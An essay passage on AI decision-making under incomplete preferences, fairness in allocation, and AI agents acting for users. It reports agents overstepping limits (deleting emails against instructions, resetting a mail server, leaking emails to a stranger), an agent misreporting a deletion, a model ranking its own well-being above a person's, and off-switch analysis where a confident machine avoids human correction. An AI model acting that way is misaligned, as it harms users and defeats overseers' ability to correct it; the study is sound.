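| Larger box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It is unclear whether the traveller must take the larger box. Taking the other seems foolish, because each box offers an even chance of either holiday and the larger one also has $20 in it. But the traveller also knows that either choice would be acceptable if both boxes were open. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with $20 and the beach, and the traveller has no preference. The same is true, with the holidays swapped, if it landed tails.

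Hare turned each line of thought into a theory. Prospectism permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in the traveller's preferences. However the traveller fills them, $20 is better than nothing, so prospectism permits only the larger box. Deferentialism lets the traveller defer to the preferences they would have if they knew what was in the boxes, and so permits either box. Hare leans towards prospectism.

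Doody shows why no theory can satisfy both sides. Without its $20, the larger box would offer the same prizes with the same chances as the regular box, so the traveller should be indifferent between them. Adding the $20 improves the larger box whichever way the coin landed, so the traveller should now prefer it. Yet however the coin landed, the traveller does not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's. Anyone who allows gaps in preferences must reject some step of this argument. Prospectists think that only the prizes and their probabilities matter. Their opponents think it also matters which prizes occur together, because that determines how the two boxes compare.

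Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, side with the opponents. They hold that an option is permissible if, in every state, its result would be no worse than those of the alternatives. They contrast Hare's puzzle with a case in which a single box contains one of the vouchers, and the traveller can take it with or without $20. Refusing the money would then be irrational, because the traveller would prefer having it whichever voucher is inside. The traveller has no such preference in Hare's puzzle, where there are two boxes.

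They also reject the argument that the $20 is a reason to take the larger box while nothing favours the other. In their counterexample, a man has lost all his clothes in a fire, and a charity offers him a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The vouchers are in two boxes, arranged by a coin toss, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the casual voucher is in the left-hand box and each box also contains a suit. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped and neither box contains a suit. Having both a suit and casual clothes would be far better for him than any other result. Each voucher is as likely to be in one box as the other, and so is a suit, so the dollar seems to favour the right-hand box. But he should take the left-hand box, because only that one could give him both kinds of clothes.

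The example shows that reasons cannot always be added up one item at a time, but it does not refute prospectism, which compares whole results and would also let him take the left-hand box. And in Hare's puzzle, the money doesn't affect how enjoyable either holiday is. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends comparing options by their chances of better results, even when some results cannot be ranked.

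The case for taking the money is stronger when an agent chooses for many people. Suppose a travel agent faces the same puzzle for 10,000 clients, with a separate coin toss for each. Always taking the larger box brings in $200,000 and typically changes the total number of skiing holidays by only about 80. As a group, the clients get almost the same mix of holidays, plus about $2,500 for each holiday that differs. A single client may still reasonably feel that either box would do.

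Gaps in preferences can also cost an agent money. A traveller with a skiing voucher might swap it for a beach voucher, pay ten cents to exchange that for a beach voucher with $20, and then swap this for a skiing voucher. Each step looks acceptable, but the traveller ends up with a skiing voucher again and ten cents less. A program with a single objective function would not do this. Bales and colleagues leave the problem open, but mention that an agent might avoid it by sticking to a plan or taking its earlier choices into account.

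### Who should make a hard choice

Goodman concludes from parity that there are decisions AI should never make. Machine learning needs an objective function, and no objective function can represent options that are on a par. A machine also can't learn the right function by watching people, the method the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, because people facing a hard choice may form their preference only by choosing.

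Goodman's main example is the design of a fair hiring program. He cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that three attractive conditions of fairness generally cannot all hold at once, even approximately. One requires the program's predictions to be equally accurate for men and women, and the other two concern the average scores each sex receives. Goodman says the competing definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one, and that delegating such a choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

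The proof shows that the conditions conflict, but conflicting options need not be on a par. For a particular job, one definition of fairness may be clearly better than another. Wang (2025) makes a similar point about optimisation in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Instead of adding up a score, some programs list every option that no other option beats on all counts. Such a list can include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, because only the second provides cake, even though the choice between them is easy.

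Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that, because of parity, machines should be redesigned to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports the fuller version of the proposal that Chang presented at Oxford in February 2025. Someone choosing between partners who are on a par can drift into a life with Harry or commit to him. Committing to Harry makes him the best partner for that person, which he was not before. A machine might predict the commitment perfectly, but if the person never makes it, Harry is no better than the others and the machine has the person's values wrong.

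*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers and philosophers are building simple versions of the model. In recruitment, the program would flag a hard choice between two candidates, and the hiring committee would decide which values mattered most. The committee's answer would settle the case and change how the program ranked later candidates.

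Wang objects that Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means, or why a machine that chooses for people must find the same choices hard. People have relied on ordinary software for decades without requiring this. Sending every hard choice to a person would also defeat the purpose of many systems, and a driverless car that did so in traffic would be dangerous. Wang agrees with Chang that tossing a coin is sometimes the wrong response to a hard choice, but thinks it is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

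Chang's view of coin tosses is a bigger problem when the options are people with claims. She says that parity alone never makes it permissible to toss a coin between two options. If the committee instead commits to putting years gained ahead of time spent waiting, D gets the kidney because of an act of will by people E has never met. Committing to Harry is different, since Tom and Dick have no claim to be chosen. Broome would hold a lottery for patients whose claims are too close to compare. Chang's view may leave room for this, because she allows that other reasons, such as saving time, can justify a toss, and fairness to E is a much better reason than that.

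A commitment is easier to defend as a policy, so the committee should not make it while looking at D's file. If the committee decides in January that years gained will count for more, and publishes this before it knows who will need a kidney, it can treat later patients alike.

### Several objective functions at once

Wang suggests a way for a program to detect hard choices. The designer would give it several objective functions, each with a different but permissible set of weights. If all of them score the same option higher, the program prefers it. If all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. Wang takes the underlying idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either.

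Suppose the committee thinks that a year of waiting should count for at least one year of life gained and at most two.

| Weight of a year's wait | D's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| 2 | 20 + 2 = 22 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

One function favours D and the other favours E, so the program flags the choice. Giving D another month doesn't remove the flag, as the small-improvement argument requires. Both functions would favour D only if D gained more than two extra years.

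At least in principle, this answers Goodman's claim that parity defeats optimisation, but Wang has not tested whether it would work in practice. It also replaces one debatable weight with two, and a patient who just fails to win under both could ask why the range stops at 2 rather than 1.9.

Once the program has flagged the choice, it can ask a person, pick at random or change its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang doubts that current systems can change their objectives the way people do, and worries about the risks of letting them. A machine that can revise its objectives might do so in ways nobody wanted, and its choices would be harder to explain. The coordinator's program doesn't need this ability, because someone at the hospital can decide between D and E within a day.

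### Adding up the wishes of several principals

A famous argument for giving a single objective function to a program that serves several people comes from Harsanyi's 1955 work. He assumed that the preferences of each member of a group, and those of the group itself, fit expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the group's objective function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the group also prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse, the weights can all be positive.

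Expected utility theory values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, both for each member and for the group. If the group's utility also depends only on its members' utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them, even though adding is not itself an assumption.

The theorem leaves open what the weights should be. Choosing them requires a comparison between one person's gains and another's, which the members' choices cannot supply. Suppose a program must pick one of two plans for two principals:

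| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First principal | 10 | 4 |
| Second principal | 2 | 6 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 |
| Sum with the second principal's numbers doubled | 14 | 16 |

Doubling the second principal's numbers doesn't change what she would choose, because every average she compares doubles too, but it changes which plan has the larger sum. However much the program learns about her choices, somebody must still judge how much she would gain compared with the first principal. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in someone else's position. A parent may know two children well enough to do this, but a hospital program is unlikely to have such detailed information about thousands of patients.

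The theorem's assumptions are also open to dispute. Diamond's example challenges the assumption that the group's preferences should follow expected utility theory, and the preferences of members with risk-weighted utility don't follow it. Broome's reply defends the theorem against Diamond's example, but only if unfairness counts as a harm to someone.

Some principals may object to adding up utilities at all. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's argument that, where people reasonably disagree about morality, three ways of aligning AI with human values fail to give a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. The three are crowdsourcing judgements, training on human feedback and training on a written set of principles. If the committee's members have agreed to vote, the outvoted ones have a reason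 to accept the result. They would not have that reason if the result came from a calculation of their utilities.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argued more broadly against building AI to maximise human preferences. According to Ou's blog post of the same title (2026), they object to treating preferences as a sufficient expression of values and as the basis of rational behaviour. Wang writes that they propose aligning AI with norms that suit its role. A program acting as a transplant coordinator would then follow the norms for a good one.

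Wang replies that data on preferences are plentiful, and that using them is more democratic than relying on experts to work out the norms. Wang adds that the norms of a role can conflict, which also produces hard choices. But Wang does not defend preferences as a complete guide to values. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have talked themselves into preferring it, and a program given only the choice cannot distinguish these cases. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether aligning a machine with people's preferences aligns it with their values.

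Wang is right that norms would not settle the choice between D and E, but the norms of the coordinator's role forbid bribes, require her to check the files, and specify whom she must consult. A program that has no ranking can use these norms to work out how to proceed, but it cannot get that guidance from a record of the committee's past choices.

### Constraints and richer objectives

Defenders of maximising can accept much of this and either put more into the objective function or limit what the program may do to increase it. Suppose A's transplant has a benefit of 10 and B's has a benefit of 8, though their claims are equally strong. The hospital requires that each patient have at least a 0.3 chance of the kidney. If A's chance is p, the average benefit is

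10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p

This rises with p, so the program makes p as large as the rule allows. The best policy is a lottery that gives A a 0.7 chance and B a 0.3 chance, and it is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

Giving the kidney straight to A would be worth 10, so B's guaranteed chance costs 0.6. A coin toss would be worth 9.

Without the constraint, the designer could not get this result by changing the weights on the two benefits. The program gives the kidney to A if B's weighted benefit is below 10, and to B if it is above 10. At exactly 10, all lotteries score equally, so the weights do not select one.

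It does not fully answer Diamond, however. If both benefits were 9, every lottery from 0.7 to 0.3 in A's favour to 0.7 to 0.3 in B's would be worth the same, and the program would have no reason to choose an even one. A richer objective can supply the reason. For example, the designer could subtract a penalty for unequal chances:

8 + 2p − 1.25(2p − 1)²

The penalty is zero for an even toss and 1.25 if one patient has no chance. With benefits of 10 and 8, the program again chooses chances of 0.7 and 0.3, but with equal benefits it now chooses an even toss. It still maximises a single number, but that number now scores the policy as a whole and is no longer an average of scores for outcomes, so the designer has given up expected utility in its usual form.

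Both devices need limits. Four patients cannot each have a 0.3 chance of one kidney, because the chances would add up to more than 1. Guaranteeing Bonny a minimum chance would also be absurd in Hooker's case, where Ann needs the medicine to save her life and Bonny needs it to save a finger. The hospital has to decide which claims are close enough in strength for the guarantee to apply.

The constraint limits the damage from a mistake in comparing people's gains, but it does not solve the problem of how to compare them, because the figures of 10 and 8 already assume a common scale. If the designer had wrongly doubled B's figure to 16, the program would have given the 0.7 chance to B instead of A. A would still have had a 0.3 chance, whereas without the constraint A would have had none.

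Parity also remains a problem, because there are no agreed figures for D and E to put into the formula. With the guarantee in place, each function would give the patient it favours a 0.7 chance. The committee could choose an even toss, which is halfway between the two results, or publish a policy on waiting time for future patients. The program can calculate how far each option would fall short of the best score under each function, but the committee has to choose between them.

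## AI agents acting for a user

Suppose a manager is travelling when a training company offers her team one free place on a course. Her AI assistant, which reads her email and can make bookings for her, has until six o'clock to reply. Two employees, Ines and Joel, have asked to go. The manager is the assistant's principal, and Ines and Joel are claimants. The assistant can message her, but she is in meetings, and she uses an assistant partly to reduce interruptions.

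### When to ask and when to act

From her past choices, the assistant infers that she would send Ines. Let p be its confidence in this, L the loss to the manager if it books the wrong person, and c the cost of asking her. If it acts on its guess, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and she gives the right answer, the loss is only c. It should therefore act only when

(1 − p)L < c

Suppose L is 10 and c is 1. At p = 0.7, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than c, so it should book Ines. The expected loss equals c at p = 0.9.

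The assistant can sometimes reduce the harm from a mistake instead of making the mistake less likely. If the training company allows name changes until Friday, the assistant can book Ines provisionally and tell the manager. If correcting the booking would be a loss of only 2 for the manager, the expected loss at p = 0.7 falls to 0.6, and the assistant doesn't need to interrupt her.

Asking is also less useful if she may not answer in time. If she has a one in four chance of replying before six, and the assistant will otherwise follow its guess, asking prevents only a quarter of the expected loss from guessing. At p = 0.7 that is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the loss from asking.

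All this depends on p being accurate. An assistant that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 2, not 0.5, and should have asked. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite several studies in which language models expressed high confidence in wrong answers. The designer who sets the threshold also faces the moral proxy problem, because a 5 per cent error rate that may suit one manager produces 5,000 wrong bookings in 100,000.

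### What the rule leaves out

L measures only how bad a mistake is for the manager. If she barely minds who goes, L might be 0.5, and the assistant would never have a reason to ask, even if the course will decide whether Ines or Joel gets promoted. If she doesn't mind at all, no booking counts as a mistake. The assistant could then give every place to whoever comes first in the alphabet, and Joel would have good reason to object.

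A designer could add the employees' losses to L, but this would not help if the manager's own choice were unfair. Suppose she would pass over Joel because he took paternity leave. The assistant may be 99 per cent sure of this, so under the rule it should act. But it should not carry out her bias, just as the coordinator should not carry out her committee's bias against foreign names.

Now suppose the manager would certainly choose Ines, and for good reasons. The decision may still be hers to make. If she has told the assistant that she chooses who goes on courses, it doesn't matter how confident the assistant is. Even if she hasn't, she will have to explain the choice to Joel. She might also reconsider when asked, perhaps because she remembers that Ines went last year.

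She can give the assistant authority in advance, for instance by telling it to send whoever has waited longest. But if she approves a list of bookings without reading it, she hasn't made the decision herself, just as the farmer's trustees hadn't when they signed the papers he put in front of them. So the assistant should first check whether she has left the decision to it, and use the formula only if she has.

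### Machines that are unsure what their users want

The formula treats the manager's aims as something the assistant may get wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors built a theory on this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The machine therefore has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach. For example, the manager might explain one choice at length to help the assistant make the next twenty better.

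Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls machines that are uncertain of their principal's goals "humble", and expects them to seek clarification more often. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors showed why such a machine would also let a person stop it. It can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person block it. Suppose that booking Ines is worth 4 to the manager if she is the right choice and −6 if she isn't, and that p is 0.7:

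| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book Ines | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Propose Ines and let the manager block it | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 |

Proposing is best because the manager will block the booking only when it is bad. This advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and it can disappear if she makes mistakes. Suppose that one time in five she blocks a good booking or approves a bad one. At p = 0.7, proposing is still better, at 1.88. At p = 0.95, booking Ines outright is worth 3.5 and proposing only 2.98, so the machine does better by not giving her the chance to object. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that programming errors can also remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction.

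In an assistance game, the manager's say matters only for the information it gives the machine. A right to decide would still be hers when her choice is predictable, and even when it is likely to be wrong. Joel's interests also count in the game only as far as the manager cares about them.

An agent cannot easily learn a user's aims from her behaviour. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, point out that many different sets of aims can explain the same behaviour, and that people do not always act in their own interests. They also advise against letting a system keep learning its user's aims while it operates, because the system could manipulate what it learns.

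### Whether models ask when they should

In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave language models problems with one missing fact and asked them to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time on logic and planning problems. Some models failed to choose the right question even for problems they could solve when they had all the facts.

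In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a more practical test by removing details from requests to fix software. Models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, but did much better on the incomplete ones when they asked the user questions. Both tests used older models, so their scores are out of date.

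An agent may act without asking even when it has been told to ask or has recognised that it should. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. Cheong and colleagues cite a case from another study in which an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting someone else's request, then granted it without asking. Being better at noticing gaps or estimating p would not have helped in either case. An email program that deletes nothing until its owner clicks a button would have helped the researcher.

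### Proposals to treat AI agents as fiduciaries

Agency law would govern much of the manager's relationship with a human secretary. It requires an agent to be loyal to the principal and to stay within the authority the principal has given. Several scholars want to apply these duties to AI agents or to the companies that provide them.

Principals seldom spell out an agent's authority in full. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that this authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose a principal allows $100 for a document to arrive by ten the next morning. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. By the same reasoning, if the manager has told an assistant to deal with her email, it can probably thank the training company for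 its offer, but it can hardly assume that it may choose between Ines and Joel.

Kolt adds that the law sometimes requires agents to ask what their instructions mean. He notes that asking burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating, which is the same trade-off as in the formula.

Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary duties into a procedure for designers. The designer establishes the setting in which the system will work, identifies its principals, assesses their interests and, if there are several principals, decides how to combine those interests. The designer considers how to make the system loyal and careful only after completing these steps.

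They prefer AI that is loyal to the user's best interests over AI that simply obeys, because users' instructions are always incomplete. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. An assistant built this way could remind the manager that Joel's contract promises him training. But if it booked Joel after she had named Ines, it would be making a decision that belongs to her.

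### What the proposals offer Ines and Joel

According to Benthall and Shekman, the employees' position depends on whether they are the assistant's principals. They might be if the firm provides the assistant for the whole team, and the assistant would then owe them impartiality, as a trustee does to several beneficiaries. If it serves only the manager, Ines and Joel have only the protection that the law gives any outsider.

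Kolt thinks loyalty to a single user is too narrow. An agent that runs an online shop for its owner might charge some customers unfairly or buy from suppliers that badly harm the environment. He wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, but leaves open whose interests these are and what to do when they conflict. This would give Joel more protection in principle, but neither he nor the assistant's designer could tell what he was owed.

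Riedl and Desai say an agent should put its principal first except where that would break the law. In their example, a user wants a record player for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones but buys the more expensive one because its seller opposes cruelty to animals, which the agent was trained to care about. They consider this disloyal. An assistant that chose Joel because its training made it favour parents would be disloyal to the manager in the same way.

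They also want agents to tell outsiders whom they act for. In agency law, a third party can often rely on the signs of authority that a principal has given an agent. If the manager lets the assistant write from her work account and it orders a second place at full price, the training company may be able to hold her firm to the order, even though she never authorised it.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and stop it from steering users towards the companies' own products against the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only for the user's task unless the user agreed to more, and would need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes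 actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty first in sectors such as health care and finance. They oppose a general requirement for human approval because it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

At present, an agent usually logs in with its user's own details, so a bank cannot tell when a request exceeds what the user authorised. Proposed digital credentials would let a bank or shop check who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised. They would protect the training company, which deals with the assistant directly, but would do little for Joel, who never deals with it and may not know that it chose between him and Ines.

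### The case that AI agents are not ready

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot yet fill the role of a legal agent. Agency law assumes that a principal gives instructions to an agent with independent judgment. But the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the developer who builds an assistant from it and the user all shape what the assistant does, and the user cannot see most of this influence.

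They also argue that AI agents fail at loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In one study they cite, most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, an agent disclosed 124 emails containing details like bank accounts and medical records after a stranger said the request was urgent. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. One told a researcher it had deleted certain names, but it had removed them only from a stored file and still had them in the current session.

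Fiduciary duties work partly because human agents who break them can lose money, their reputation or their freedom, but an AI agent has none of these to lose.

Developers may correct many of the failures in these studies, so that evidence could soon be out of date. The argument about what an agent has to lose does not depend on how capable the agent is, but it is an objection only to placing the duties on the software. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree that placing them there would be pointless, and Benthall and Shekman define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds the duties its operator owes. The harder problem for both proposals is working out which of several companies caused a particular harm. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, and presuming against whichever party was better placed to control the risk.

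This matters most to third parties. A human agent who injures someone through negligence or fraud is personally liable, even when working for somebody else. Software cannot pay damages, so unless the law makes a company responsible, the injured person has one fewer party to sue. Cheong and colleagues also warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user could be dangerous, because it would ignore its provider's safeguards whenever the user wanted. However, a human agent's loyalty has limits, including a duty to refuse unlawful instructions, and the danger would come from an AI agent that learned loyalty without those limits.

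### What developers' rules require

AI companies have also published rules for how their models should behave, though both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models do not always follow them.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals, whose instructions Anthropic's model Claude should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should consider. The manager would be a principal, and Joel would be one of the others. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within their own purview, so if it disagrees with the manager, it may voice its concerns but should normally do as she wishes. It should ask about genuine ambiguities but avoid unnecessary questions during simple tasks.

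When these aims conflict, being ethical generally takes priority over being helpful. Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly do the work badly. Joel's training place is a much smaller matter than severe harm, so Claude would have to judge how far to resist an unfair choice.

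OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on ranking sources of instructions. The October 2025 version, since updated, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Text the model finds in emails or on web pages has no authority by default. If Joel writes to the assistant, "Book me on the course", the assistant must not treat this as an instruction, although his request still matters to a fair choice.

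An agent should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. For example, an agent told to "clean up my desktop" might wrongly assume that the user wants every file on it deleted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

The highest-level rules, which no user can override, mostly forbid conduct such as breaking the law or causing physical harm. If passing over Joel for taking paternity leave is unlawful, the assistant must not do it, even if the manager wants it to. When two of these rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This is sensible if waiting is safe, but here the team will lose the place at six o'clock.

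Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 but was not yet using it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the booking system required the manager's approval, an assistant following the code would have to lose the place rather than use the manager's password to approve the booking.

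Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a formula for when the model should ask, and both leave much of that decision to the model. They differ more over how to protect people like Joel. Anthropic relies heavily on the model's ethical judgement, which can cover choices that are unfair but legal. Fixed prohibitions are easier for a user to predict and leave less room for the model's own values. Riedl and Desai would see those values as a threat to the model's loyalty to the user, so it matters what the values are.

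### Whom models favour

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, showed each pair in both orders, and looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Larger models tended to make more consistent choices.

Researchers calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI had not announced these rankings, and users would not see them in ordinary conversation.

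The ratio of ten to one may reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak sensitivity to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Suppose that a tenfold increase adds 0.5, and that one Japanese life has a utility 0.5 higher than one American life. The ratio is then ten to one. If a tenfold increase added 5, the same gap would give a ratio of only about 1.26.

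The models also had to choose one outcome from each pair, so they could not answer that two lives matter equally. Under that rule, a slight but consistent lean towards one answer looks like a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers present questions can greatly alter the cultural values a model appears to hold. Answers about imaginary deaths also may not predict how an assistant would choose between two employees.

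David Rozado ran a test closer to the manager's problem in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). He gave 22 models job descriptions for 70 occupations, each with a pair of suitable CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. He showed each pair twice, with the names swapped, so a model judging only the CVs would choose men and women equally often. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time.

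These candidates were fictional, the models could not ask for more information, and newer models may behave differently. But the effect of order is a reason to be cautious about letting a model simply pick. If the assistant always lists employees alphabetically and has a similar bias, Ines will have an advantage over Joel every time, and neither the manager nor Joel will know. Similar questions arise when researchers ask models to choose between kidney patients.

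The manager can check for this by giving the assistant both files twice, the second time with the order reversed and the names swapped. If its choice follows the name or the position, it has not found a relevant difference between the files. If she then decides on a draw, the assistant should use a random number generator, because a language model asked to pick someone at random may still favour one of them. It should also keep a record of the draw for her to show Joel.

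## AI systems allocating for institutions

The manager's assistant chooses between Ines and Joel once, so a mistake against Joel would deny him one training place. A large employer may use a program to score thousands of applicants, and other employers may use the same program. The same kind of mistake could then keep someone from getting any of the jobs they apply for.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that institutions should often use machine-learning scores to set the odds in a lottery instead of always giving the goods to the highest scorers. They start from Broome's theory of claims. If a program scores two patients 0.51 and 0.49 and always gives the kidney to the higher score, the second patient's claim counts for nothing, although it is almost as strong. The second patient still has that claim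 after the first receives the kidney, and a lottery would have acknowledged it by giving them a chance of winning.

Scores are also uncertain. A program cannot observe how well an applicant will do a job, so it estimates this from how similar people did. In one widely used set of American census data, 95 per cent of people share all their recorded features with at least one high earner and at least one low earner. Two equally accurate models may give the same person different scores, and removing one individual from the training data can greatly change another's score.

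When many institutions rank people in the same way, the same people lose at all of them. Over 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use hiring tools from the same vendor. Losses can also build up over time. Someone who gets poor medical care becomes sicker, and a program that favours patients with a long life expectancy will then rank them lower for the next treatment.

### Three applicants and three employers

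The basic lottery that Jain and colleagues propose gives each person a chance in proportion to their claim:

chance of winning = the person's claim / the sum of all claims still in the draw

The program draws one winner, removes that person and repeats until no places are left. Suppose three applicants have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If there is one place, these are their chances of getting it. If there are two places and the applicant with the 0.5 claim wins the first, the other two have chances of 60 and 40 per cent for the second.

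To measure how often the same people lose, Jain and colleagues use the systemic exclusion rate, which is the share of people who get nothing from any of the institutions. Suppose three employers each have one interview place, and an applicant can win more than one. If all three employers rank the applicants, they all choose the first, and two out of three applicants get nothing. The rate is 67 per cent. If each employer holds its own weighted draw, an applicant gets nothing only by losing all three, so the average rate is

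(0.5³ + 0.7³ + 0.8³) / 3 = (0.125 + 0.343 + 0.512) / 3 = 0.33

The draws are less accurate. If each claim is the applicant's chance of being good enough to hire, ranking fills a place with a suitable person half the time. A weighted draw does so 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 38 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic gives the results of other methods:

| Method | Applicants who get nothing | Places filled by suitable people |
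|---|---|---|
| All three employers rank | 67% | 50% |
| One holds a weighted draw, two rank | 50% | 46% |
| All three hold weighted draws | 33% | 38% |
| All three hold equal draws | 30% | 33% |
| The employers agree to take one applicant each | 0% | 33% |

A single employer can therefore do a lot of good without waiting for the others. But the table also shows why an institution should not simply minimise the exclusion rate. Equal draws exclude fewer people than weighted ones because they ignore the strength of claims. The rate also counts everyone who gets nothing, however strong or weak their claims.

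### What randomising costs

Hooker's objection to weighted lotteries applies to programs too. If one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 1 per cent chance, a weighted lottery will occasionally give it to the second. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which decides the clearest cases without a draw. With 100 applicants and 20 places, for example, the top ten could get places outright and the next twenty could draw for the other ten. In a simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, and most claims near the average, a partial lottery reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent. It also reduced systemic exclusion by more than a fifth when there were more than two institutions.

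Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on 2003 records of unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, who would then get help. Choosing the people with the highest scores was right about 63 per cent of the time. They then trained 11 versions of each model on different samples of the data. People picked by every version got a place outright, while those picked by only some entered a draw, with better odds if more versions had picked them. With one common type of model, this put 32 per cent of the places into the draw and reduced accuracy only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. With a less stable type, 74 per cent of the places went into the draw, and accuracy fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent.

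Drawing lots worsens outcomes only slightly, because the draw includes only people whom the program can hardly tell apart. Jain and colleagues suggest that the loss may not be real, since nobody knows the true strength of the claims. In the Swiss test, however, they compared the choices with what happened, and the ranking still did slightly better than the draw. An employer may not notice a difference of that size. If a hospital's transplants succeeded 2 percentage points less often, 20 more would fail in every thousand, and the hospital would need a better reason for using the draw than a small gain in fairness.

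A weighted draw also inherits the program's mistakes. If the program scores an applicant's claim at 0.2 when it is really 0.4, the draw gives them too small a chance, though a ranking might have given them none. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that when a good is very scarce and predictions are very uncertain, a program that predicts better for some groups than others can allocate very unequally between them. For example, a program with little data on immigrants may give them all middling scores. A cut-off at the top 5 per cent would then exclude nearly all of them, however strong their claims. A draw would admit some of them, but better data would help the program identify those with the strongest claims.

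Randomising is easiest to defend when the options are equally good. In a kidney exchange, patients whose relatives are willing but unsuitable donors swap donors, and a program searches for the best set of swaps. Several sets may be equally good, but the program has to return one. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) reports that without deliberate randomisation, patients' chances of being included can be highly unfair. Designing the lottery for fairness significantly raised the chances of including hard-to-match patient-donor pairs. A programmer who doesn't consider ties may therefore accidentally favour some patients because of how the software searches.

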